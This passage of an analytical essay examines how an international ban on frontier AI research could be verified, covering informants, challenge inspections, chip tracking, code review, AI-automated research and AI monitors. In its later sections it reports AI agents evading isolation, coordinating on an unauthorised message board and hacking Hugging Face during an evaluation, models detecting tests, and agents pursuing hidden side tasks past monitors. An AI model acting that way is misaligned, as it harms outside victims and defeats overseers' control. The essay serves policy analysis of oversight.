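The draft offers informants unusually broad protection. It covers employees, contractors, officials and suppliers, along with relatives who help them or are at risk. Members could not retaliate against any of them, and contracts that forbid disclosure would have no force. Members would also offer informants and their families asylum, travel documents and help to reach safety. The provision for families responds to the problem created by China's travel curbs but doesn't solve it, because a family could leave only if the government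 accused of running a covert project let them go.

A more basic problem is that the text requires the technical body both to protect informants' identities, revealing them only when strictly necessary, and to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reported a Chinese project, the second rule would seem to require the body to send her report to Beijing. Anonymous reporting would help, though a detailed account of a small project might still identify its source. The drafters should fix this by adding an exception for informants.

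The draft also leaves out cash rewards, because some governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their country. Scher is keener on them in his later paper, noting that the American securities regulator's scheme has paid informants over $2 billion since 2010. However, that scheme pays informants a share of the penalties it collects. Governments are unlikely to collect penalties from a foreign state's secret laboratory, so they would have to set aside money for fixed rewards.

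A member could request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site if someone produced credible information about it. Once the council agreed, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from another member could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host country and the requesting country would both have to approve the inspectors. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

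Even at the earlier illustration's low end of 2,500 clusters, twenty visits would cover less than 1 percent, so these inspections could only follow up leads. The 24-hour rule also works better for large sites, because nobody can dismantle a big data centre in a day. A small research group leaves much less for inspectors to find.

### When a council member is the suspect

The council can order a challenge inspection only by consensus. As long as the United States and China are its only two members, each can block any inspection on its own territory or in a friendly country. Challenge inspections are therefore least effective against the two governments with the most chips and researchers.

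Consensus matters less at declared sites, where inspectors would already be present and any training run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from the American and Chinese inspectors. A covert project would be at an undeclared site, which the veto protects from inspection.

If China blocked an inspection, the United States could still use the dispute procedure. China would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, but a formal finding that it had broken the agreement would again require consensus. American intelligence services would continue to investigate, and if they found credible evidence, Article XII would let the United States act alone. It would normally start with sanctions and could, as a last resort, launch cyberattacks or military strikes on the facility. The council would review such an attack, but the attacker would have a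 vote. The same rules would apply if China suspected the United States.

This leaves few options between suspicion and force, which is dangerous because an inspection is the easiest way to settle a false alarm. Refusing one would be some evidence of guilt, but perhaps not much. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a Chinese military site hides an AI project. If a guilty government would refuse inspection 90 percent of the time and an innocent one with other secrets would refuse 30 percent of the time, a refusal raises the chance to 25 percent. That is far too low to justify an attack, but high enough to make the United States consider a secret project of its own.

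Other designs avoid the veto. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. In the supplement's version of the AI treaty, Article III creates a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Article X lets a majority approve an inspection, so a suspect on the council would need at least seven other members to withhold their votes to block one.

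Scher and colleagues presumably chose consensus because neither the United States nor China would join an agreement that let other members vote to send inspectors into its military bases. However, the two governments could bar a suspected country from voting on its own case. With only two members, each could then inspect the other on request, and the limit of 20 inspections a year would prevent harassment. Even this change might achieve less than it seems to, since no country has ever used its right to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

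### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 mechanisms that could support a research ban, including most of those in the draft. Eight would help against covert projects, 12 would apply to declared organisations, five would check what declared chips are doing, and three would keep dangerous knowledge and AI systems from spreading. Five of the 28 only prevent or discourage violations.

Scher would counter covert projects with informants, intelligence gathering on known and unknown targets, interviews, lie detection and international search warrants. A judge accepted by the host country could approve the warrants. He would also consider sting operations, in which officers pretend to recruit or rent chips for a covert project. Stings might help mainly by making researchers suspicious of real recruiters. Heads of government could also tell their staff that joining a covert project is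 a serious offence, even if a superior orders it. In 1973, the CIA director similarly ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

Five or more employees from different divisions of a declared organisation could regularly sign a statement that it is doing no restricted research. This would cost little, but Scher thinks it would not work against a highly competent violator. A much more intrusive measure would have researchers work in secure rooms without personal devices, on computers that inspectors monitor. Inspectors could also teach researchers the rules, demand records, watch chip factories and the use of chip-design software, and test new AI models for improvements that nobody can explain. Those tests can only prompt an investigation, partly because some models can detect when they are being tested.

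The checks on declared chips include scanning what users ask AI models to do, reviewing training data, looking for signs of forbidden experiments and allowing only approved models to run. Scher particularly values reviewing the code for every substantial training run. A group might develop a new method on a small hidden cluster but need a large, monitored one to exploit it, and inspectors would then notice the unfamiliar method. Code review would not stop a state that also had a large hidden cluster.

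The remaining three mechanisms would keep existing algorithms and data secret and limit the development and spread of AI systems that can do AI research.

### Watching declared organisations

Code review would probably be the most important verification method inside a company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. An AI system would read code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations, so human inspectors would not see trade secrets. Inspectors would need to know that the system had read everything it was supposed to, and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged it.

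A system for reviewing code changes would also have to make few errors. If 5,000 technical staff each made ten changes to their code a week, the system would review 2.6 million changes a year. A false positive rate of one in a thousand would produce 2,600 false alarms a year, or about ten per working day across the industry, which a small team could handle. At one in a hundred, the team would face about a hundred a day and might start dismissing them without much thought.

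Resident auditors could notice things that are not in the code, such as a team whose work nobody will explain. The United States has stationed inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant since 1978, typically two per plant. Two auditors at each of 20 leading developers would come to only 40 people, but each would be responsible for about 125 technical staff and would have to rely on software to decide where to look.

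Scher would also require high-risk organisations and researchers to register their plans before starting work, although plans do not reliably predict results. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, because someone who intended to break the ban would not register that plan. It would also remove an excuse for violations. If inspectors later found restricted research, either the authorities had approved it by mistake or the researchers had bypassed registration, which would itself be an obvious offence.

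Review before publication comes later, when there is something definite to judge. Although the discovery has already been made by then, review can stop thousands of other people from using it. Many computer scientists develop their code in public, and those working in high-risk areas would have to stop doing so. Scher suggests automated screening to reduce delays.

Scher does not rate how well each mechanism would work against his three kinds of violator. Judging by their sources of information, the mechanisms would probably perform as follows.

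| Mechanism | Covert state project | Established developer | Academics and small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and protection for informants | among the best options, but informants face great danger | good, with many potential informants | weak, because few people know |
| Interviews | useful only if monitors know whom to ask and the person can speak freely | good | fair for researchers on a register |
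| Resident auditors | none | good | too many groups to cover |
| AI review of code | none | good if it covers all the code | only for groups that have declared themselves |
| Registration of research plans | none | prevents accidents | prevents accidents |
| Review before publication | none | good at limiting spread | fair, since people can still publish without permission |
| Challenge inspections and search warrants | good if monitors know the site and the host cannot block them | rarely needed | good once someone is under suspicion |
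| Review of training on declared clusters | stops use of those clusters only | good | fair, because it blocks large-scale tests |

Most of the mechanisms help with established developers, who are probably the most law-abiding of the three groups. Few would help against a covert state project until someone had found it.

### How soon governments could have these tools

Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible various mechanisms were and how long they would take to design and set up.

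| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes for whistleblowers | high | under 1 year |
| Interviews with AI staff | high | under 1 year |
| Register of chips, their owners and locations | high | under 1 year |
| Locating chips by how fast they answer a signal | high | 2–4 years |
| AI systems that inspect secret material and report only a result | medium | 1–4 years |
| Tamper-resistant processors that control AI chips | medium | 2–5 years |

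A high rating means Scher and Thiergart knew of no major technical obstacle. A medium rating means the mechanism needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. The ratings assume political will on the scale of America's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

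The ratings describe how easily a government could set up a mechanism, not how many violations it would detect. For example, a government could open a telephone line for informants within a year but receive no useful information. Still, Scher and Thiergart expect informants and interviews to be effective, and consider them critical if countries need an agreement soon, because most of the technical methods would not be ready.

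Governments could start tracking chips and research before they agree on a ban. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft (2026) describes a path to adoption in which the United States and China first do this at home while they begin developing ways to verify an agreement. They then tell each other about major training runs in advance, and only later negotiate binding limits and jointly test inspections. Each step would be useful even if the next never came, but companies would keep improving their models in the meantime.

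### Watching chips instead of people

Scher and Thiergart's 2024 report concentrates on chips and lists tracking key personnel as one option among many. Its main verification goals are to find chips, show that nobody is using them for a very large training run, and confirm the results of tests on AI models. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because searches may fail and developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites.

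Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check how the chips were used. The owner declares what each chip did, and inspectors verify as much of the record as they can. If the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run, the site has complied. Scher and Thiergart credited progress on this argument to Mauricio Baker and colleagues, whose 2025 paper is about verifying rules for large-scale AI development.

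Verifying a site's record of chip use works well for ruling out large training runs and badly for ruling out research. A site with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours available in thirty days. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours, so inspectors could rule one out by verifying about 61 percent of the record. They would have to verify 99.6 percent to rule out a run of 10²² FLOP, and 99.998 percent to rule out research on the scale of the original transformer paper, whose experiments would take about 11 chip-hours in total on this hardware.

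Spot checks have the same limitation. Inspectors could take a random sample of declared jobs, rerun them in a data centre that both sides trust, and compare the results. If a violator has falsified k jobs and inspectors rerun a fraction s of all declared jobs, the chance of catching at least one falsified job is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. Rerunning 1 percent of jobs gives a 95 percent chance of catching someone who falsified 300, but only a 1 percent chance of catching someone who falsified one.

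Another option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections and very slow external ones. Such a group could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. They find this promising because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. But eight chips would have been enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied, far fewer than the 128 in each group.

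Monitoring only chips would be less intrusive, since nobody would have to interview scientists or read their papers before publication. That might be enough for a halt of a year or two. Over a longer period, algorithmic progress could make verification much harder, as Scher and Thiergart warn.

### Whether anyone can define restricted research

How well inspectors can verify a ban depends on how it defines restricted research, and Scher's 2026 paper deliberately leaves open which research a ban should cover. The draft agreement defines restricted research by its effects. It restricts a better training method if the method would "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed.

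A ban on only dramatic improvements could miss many small steps, like most of those that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Few people would call any one of these steps dramatic, but they add up. Banning every improvement, however, would cover a great deal of routine engineering.

The exemption for specific applications has a similar weakness. The inventors of the transformer tested it mainly on machine translation, which looks like a specific application. A panel in 2017 might well have approved the work, and that decision would have seemed reasonable at the time.

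Safety research is the most awkward case, because the halt is meant to give scientists time to do it. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another page from the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that researchers who study how existing models work might find more efficient ways to build them. They expect this to happen long before anyone understands the models well enough to make them safe. A cautious panel would therefore have to control some safety research, even though that research could end the ban.

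For training runs above 10²² FLOP, the draft avoids much of this difficulty with a list of approved techniques. Inspectors would only have to decide whether a method was on the list, without predicting its effects. However, the rule does not cover experiments below the threshold, where many ideas start, or methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as better ways of prompting it. Scher and colleagues would have the technical body track progress in such methods separately.

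A simpler ban on all new training would be easier to enforce, because inspectors would only need to tell training from ordinary use. Scher points out that most realistic definitions would not be that simple. Governments would have to choose between a broad rule that stops useful work and a narrow one that even honest experts would sometimes misapply. No proposal seems to have solved this problem for small experiments.

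### How much research a ban would deter

Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level because of fear of punishment, social stigma and the loss of investment. He says the figure depends heavily on whether people believe the ban will be enforced.

The effect on progress would also depend on how much the remaining researchers could achieve. In the earlier example, algorithmic progress at the lowest rate Barnett cites brought a dangerous model within reach of 16 chips in a little under six years. If progress were proportional to effort, a cut to 10 percent would stretch that to about 59 years, and a cut to 1 percent to nearly 590. But researchers often duplicate each other's work, so losing most of them might slow progress less than proportionally. If progress depended on the square root of effort, the same cuts would give about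 19 and 59 years. Under that assumption, the cut to 10 percent would give only about five years at Barnett's highest rate.

So even if Scher is right about effort, a ban could delay dangerous AI by anything from a few years to centuries. His estimate is most plausible for companies, which need investors, customers and legal contracts. It is much less plausible for a government that had decided to cheat, as the Soviet Union did on biological weapons. The people who continued the research might also be unusually able or well funded, in which case 5 percent of the effort could produce much more than 5 percent of the progress.

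### Whether large covert projects would be noticed

Scher and colleagues write that a determined intelligence community would "most likely" notice a large effort with many researchers and chips. They are less confident that it would notice a few people working on a new approach with ordinary hardware. Scher sounded more worried in 2026, when he called secret data centres the most difficult challenge.

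These positions are compatible if "large" means roughly 100,000 chips. A project with 2,000 chips and 170 researchers would be much harder to notice, and the Iraqi and Soviet weapons programmes show that even a very large staff does not guarantee early discovery.

The premise may also become less true with time. Scher and colleagues think large secret state AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but governments may build them as they recognise AI's strategic importance. Monitors could start from fairly good records of the largest sites if an agreement came before such facilities were built, but otherwise they would have to find sites designed to stay hidden.

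### Privacy, repression and lawful research

Registers of scientists, monitoring software on their computers and compulsory interviews would all help a police state. Scher says some mechanisms would need extremely careful design to prevent such misuse. He considers protection for informants one of the least invasive measures, and prefers automated review that involves a human only when it finds a possible violation.

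Scher and colleagues reply that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts nuclear publications. These precedents show that such powers are legally and politically possible, but they are poor evidence that those powers are harmless. Scher and colleagues also suggest safeguards, which are more persuasive: control by several countries, narrow legal authority and openness about how officials use it.

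The draft only partly provides these safeguards. Reports on researchers would go to the Executive Council, with sensitive details kept confidential where possible, so the public might learn little about mistakes. The technical body would also pass everything it collected to two governments, so a French or Indian scientist who gave an interview would have to assume that American and Chinese intelligence services could read it. An independent court or ombudsman to hear scientists' complaints would help, but the draft creates neither.

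Lawful research would suffer even if nobody abused the system. Reviewers would sometimes misjudge harmless projects, and researchers would avoid subjects close to the banned ones. Scher and colleagues hope that the harm outside AI would be negligible. That seems optimistic, because scientists in many fields now develop their own machine-learning methods, and some would need an official to decide whether a better method for modeling proteins would also improve chatbot training. Clear exemptions and fast answers would reduce the harm but allow a few more prohibited projects through.

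None of the advocates expects to keep such a system forever. Yudkowsky and Soares say that researchers would eventually find much more efficient methods or someone would get around the ban. They guess that a permanent freeze would require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", and they would oppose a freeze even without such control. They would use the time to develop biotechnology that makes people much more intelligent, who they hope could then build superintelligence safely. Someone can support a temporary ban without accepting that plan, but would then need another way to end the ban.

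Scher and colleagues set no deadline for lifting the restrictions but suggest several conditions, including a safety field that has solved related problems for years and broad agreement that its methods work. If algorithms kept improving throughout a long halt, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and say doing so would be morally undesirable in any case.

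## What changes when AI systems do the research

Every estimate of how many people a regime would have to monitor assumes that people do the research. AI companies are trying to automate it, and Scher expects that by the time an agreement took effect, AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. Most projects now need both human experts and chips, but he writes that they will need only chips once AI systems are good enough.

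A covert project could be much smaller if AI systems did the research. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks companies of 100 people might one day do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At the lower ratio, two people could replace the 168 whom Moonshot AI credited on Kimi K2. That is an extreme case, because AI may be unable to do some of the work. If AI does a share a of the work and people do the rest at their old speed, the staff can shrink by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − a). Automating 90 percent of the work would leave about 17 people, and automating 99 percent would leave two. The size of the team therefore depends mostly on the last few tasks that need a human. At Anthropic, one of those tasks is code review, which is already a bottleneck.

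Smaller teams are also less likely to leak. With the FBI leak rate in Grimes's model, cutting a project from 200 members to 20 lowers its chance of exposure within five years from about 21 percent to 2.4 percent. A project that did not need famous researchers could avoid the conspicuous recruitment that Barnett thinks would reveal it, and its staff might not appear on any register of experts.

The need for chips would not shrink in the same way, because AI systems run on chips and need more for their experiments. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how far a shortage of computing power limits frontier research. If computing power is the main limit, replacing people with AI would reduce a covert project's staff but not make it much faster, and monitors could still look for its cluster. If skilled labour is the main limit, automation would make small hidden clusters considerably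 more dangerous.

### How far automation has gone

In September 2026, Anthropic published unusually detailed figures on how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. It rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means AL4, where the model completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning that Claude did at least large parts of it under close direction. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

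The company also reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An agent is a running copy of a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing and testing code. Anthropic was running more agents than NeurIPS 2025 had authors, though an agent fixing a small bug is hardly equivalent to a researcher. The 26 percent figure also doesn't mean that Anthropic could do without a quarter of its staff, since people still supervise that work. The company compiled the figures from its own records, such as Slack messages, while preparing to sell shares to the public.

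METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has since studied how much difference this makes, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate from test scores as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speedup.

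METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that means 80 percent of the extra speed, then without AI Anthropic would still have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR considers the 80 percent figure very uncertain. The test scores may exaggerate the improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow during the comparison period.

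Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and a company does not necessarily speed up as much as its individual employees.

An earlier analysis by METR (2026) helps explain the gap. Suppose researchers used to spend a share β of their time writing code, and AI multiplies their code output by M. In a standard economic model, their research output rises by a factor of Mᵝ. If β is one half and M is 8, that factor is 2.83. Other assumptions about how coding and other work combine give factors between about 2.3 and 2.9. The true gain could be smaller if AI writes longer code without adding functionality, or larger if AI also helps with work other than coding.

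In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI next aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028.

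AI systems have improved fastest at work where answers are easy to check. In one test, CORE-Bench, a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the success rate rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Original research has proved harder. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they suggest that good engineering was not yet enough for good research.

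Anthropic has a formal threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it based this decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, and points out that both statements can be true.

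For now, a frontier project still needs capable people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That is a big assumption, since one doubling of the rate does not show that the rate will keep rising. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind several times during the assessment.

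This complicates the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which aims to halt development before AI systems can automate AI research. Treaties take years to negotiate, so even without an explosive acceleration in AI research, a regime that relied mainly on a list of experts could be out of date before it took effect.

### What AI could do for the monitors

The same systems could help inspectors read papers, code, experiment logs and requests to AI models. By the earlier estimate, about 49 experts would need a year to read every paper submitted to NeurIPS in 2025. If an AI system read them first and passed on only 1 percent, one expert could read that share in about half a year.

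AI could also greatly reduce the number of inspectors needed to check researchers. In the earlier illustration, checking 70,000 researchers took about 705 inspectors, most of them for routine checks that took two days per researcher. If AI cut those checks to a quarter of a day, the total would fall to about 145 inspectors, not counting the technicians and chips needed to run the AI.

However, the savings depend heavily on the share of innocent people the system flags. The illustration assumes about 1 percent. At 5 percent, about 3,500 people would each need a 20-day investigation, which would require around 320 inspectors.

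Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents gives some idea of the possible scale. One monitor checks every action on the main platform before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system examines the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases each week go to a human. If each took two hours, three people could review them.

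Running these monitors can't have taken much of the company's computing power. In a sample week in July, all safety work took about 6 percent of the computation Anthropic used for AI research and development, and monitoring was presumably only part of that. Anthropic also has its own reasons to keep improving the monitors. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the company planned to be monitoring everything inside its AI development by the time it reached its acceleration threshold. A treaty body could adapt such systems instead of building new ones.

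### Flag rates and error rates

Anthropic's figures show how often its monitors block actions, but not how often those decisions are wrong. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists the company's three measures of oversight: coverage, latency (how long the monitor takes) and escalation rate. A monitor could score well on all three and still miss most of the serious violations. Many of the 21,000 blocked actions might have been harmless, and the billion that passed might include some that the monitor should have blocked.

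The way to measure how many violations a monitor misses is to plant some and count how many it catches. METR (2026) did something similar by giving agents a second task alongside their assigned one and using another model to try to detect it. Detection depended on how capable the monitor was compared with the agent, so inspectors would need models about as capable as the ones they were monitoring. Under a halt, they could use the best models from before the halt began, but a covert project that had made progress since then might have better ones.

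METR has also red-teamed a developer's actual monitors, deliberately trying to defeat them to find their weaknesses. METR's *Featured Research*, a list of its publications, includes a March 2026 exercise on Anthropic's internal agent monitoring. A treaty body should run such exercises regularly.

Inspectors can estimate a monitor's error rate at a reasonable cost by planting violations and counting how many it misses. If they plant 300 and the monitor catches every one, they can be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of similar cases, because a monitor that missed 1 percent would pass the whole test only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The estimate may not apply to violations that use a new method, which might be the most important ones, because inspectors can only write test cases from methods they already know.

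Nobody appears to have published an error rate for a monitor that looks for restricted AI research, and measuring one would be hard while governments have not defined "restricted AI research". Results from monitoring AI agents for sabotage or hacking are a poor substitute, because an agent that improves a training method may be doing what its user asked, in code that looks like ordinary engineering.

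### Proving that the monitor saw everything

Many AI companies already scan requests to their models for prohibited uses, such as help with weapons. Scher thinks that also scanning for AI research would be only slightly difficult, but that proving to outside inspectors that the scanning was comprehensive would be very difficult.

A company can truthfully report that it scanned every request on a platform, but an inspector also needs to know what ran elsewhere. For example, Anthropic's figure of 100 percent coverage applies to its most-used internal platform. If a developer with 100,000 H100s proved that monitors had covered 99.9 percent of its chip-hours over a year, the remaining 0.1 percent would equal 100 chips running all year. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, those chips could complete three training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. They could instead run agents that write code and analyse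 experiments, and Scher notes that running existing models takes relatively few chips.

He mentions one partial remedy, a cryptographically signed ledger of the code a company writes. Inspectors could use it to confirm that nobody had altered old entries, but to find code that nobody had entered, they would have to compare the ledger with independent records, such as electricity use and an inventory of chips.

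METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard it is to convince outsiders even when a company cooperates. Anthropic invited METR in, and METR said the company shared more than it had expected to receive. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said, reasonably, that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster.

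A research ban would make this conflict much worse. The inspectors at an American company would include Chinese officials, who would want to see the kind of evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public. Automated code review could keep the company's methods from those officials, but they would then have to trust the reviewer.

Outside checks can still find problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. Anthropic now plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. That access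 should make their conclusions more reliable than those of a document review. But the evaluators will be there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a treaty would have to give inspectors the right to stay even if a company wanted them to leave.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents severely tested the company's monitoring when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

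The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents had probably been responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began. It then paused some of its training.

Nine days is very fast by the standards of arms control. Iraq, for example, hid most of its nuclear programme for about ten years. But AI systems also work fast. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. A monitor that took nine days to notice a forbidden experiment of that size would be too late to stop it, though it could still catch the people responsible.

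The agents left a detailed record. METR could count their messages weeks later, which would rarely be possible with 700 human conspirators. So OpenAI had far more evidence than investigators usually get, but the difficulty was recognising its significance in time. A regime that stored every log but could not reliably review them quickly would have the same problem.

One incident at one company is limited evidence. OpenAI was looking for different things than a treaty inspector would, and it has since had strong reasons to improve its monitoring. But covert research would be harder to notice than this attack in one respect, because an agent that quietly discovers a better training method has no victim who could report it, as Hugging Face could when its systems were broken into.

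### Machine researchers are easy to log and easy to copy

An employer can record everything an AI agent reads and writes. Doing the same to a scientist would be oppressive, and in many countries illegal. Scher says that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections. If agents did most of the research at a declared laboratory, inspectors could examine it much more closely than they could a human team's work.

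Monitoring AI systems instead of people has a smaller privacy advantage while the two work together. At Anthropic, AI now plays at least a large part in more than 90 percent of research and development, so a log of what employees ask Claude to do would reveal most of what they are working on. A government that collected such logs would be monitoring scientists closely, even if it said it was monitoring only machines. The rules on who can read the logs would need to protect the people whose work they record.

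Copying is a more serious problem. A skilled researcher takes years to train and can work in only one place at a time, but anyone who has a model's weights can run as many copies as their chips allow. Scher calls AI systems "trivially copyable" and considers them much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if the models are small enough to run on consumer hardware. Unlike human researchers, copies on a state's own servers also can't defect.

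A group would need the weights of a capable model and unmonitored chips to automate restricted research in secret. Governments could try to deny it the weights. Companies could improve their security and stop releasing capable models for download, but Scher doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-resourced state. A state with a frontier developer on its territory might not need to steal the weights.

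One way to intervene earlier would be to stop companies from building models that can do AI research. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below some level on tests of AI research. Such limits would make models worse at programming, which is among the most useful things they do. They would also not affect capable models that already existed. Nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability, because a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring it out.

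Governments could instead require monitored chips to run only approved models. Each chip would then have to prove which model it was running. Scher notes that the closest precedent, copy protection on films and music, has a poor record. Even if this worked, the rule would not cover unmonitored chips.

Automation therefore helps inspectors most at declared organisations, where they can read the logs and check which models are running. It also helps covert projects, which no longer need most of the people who might have exposed them. This matters more if many chips are still outside monitored sites when capable weights become available. If governments had already found nearly all the clusters above 16 H100s, a group with stolen weights would have few places to run many agents and test their ideas. But if the weights spread before then, a group could use any undiscovered cluster of that size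 to do research with hardly any staff.
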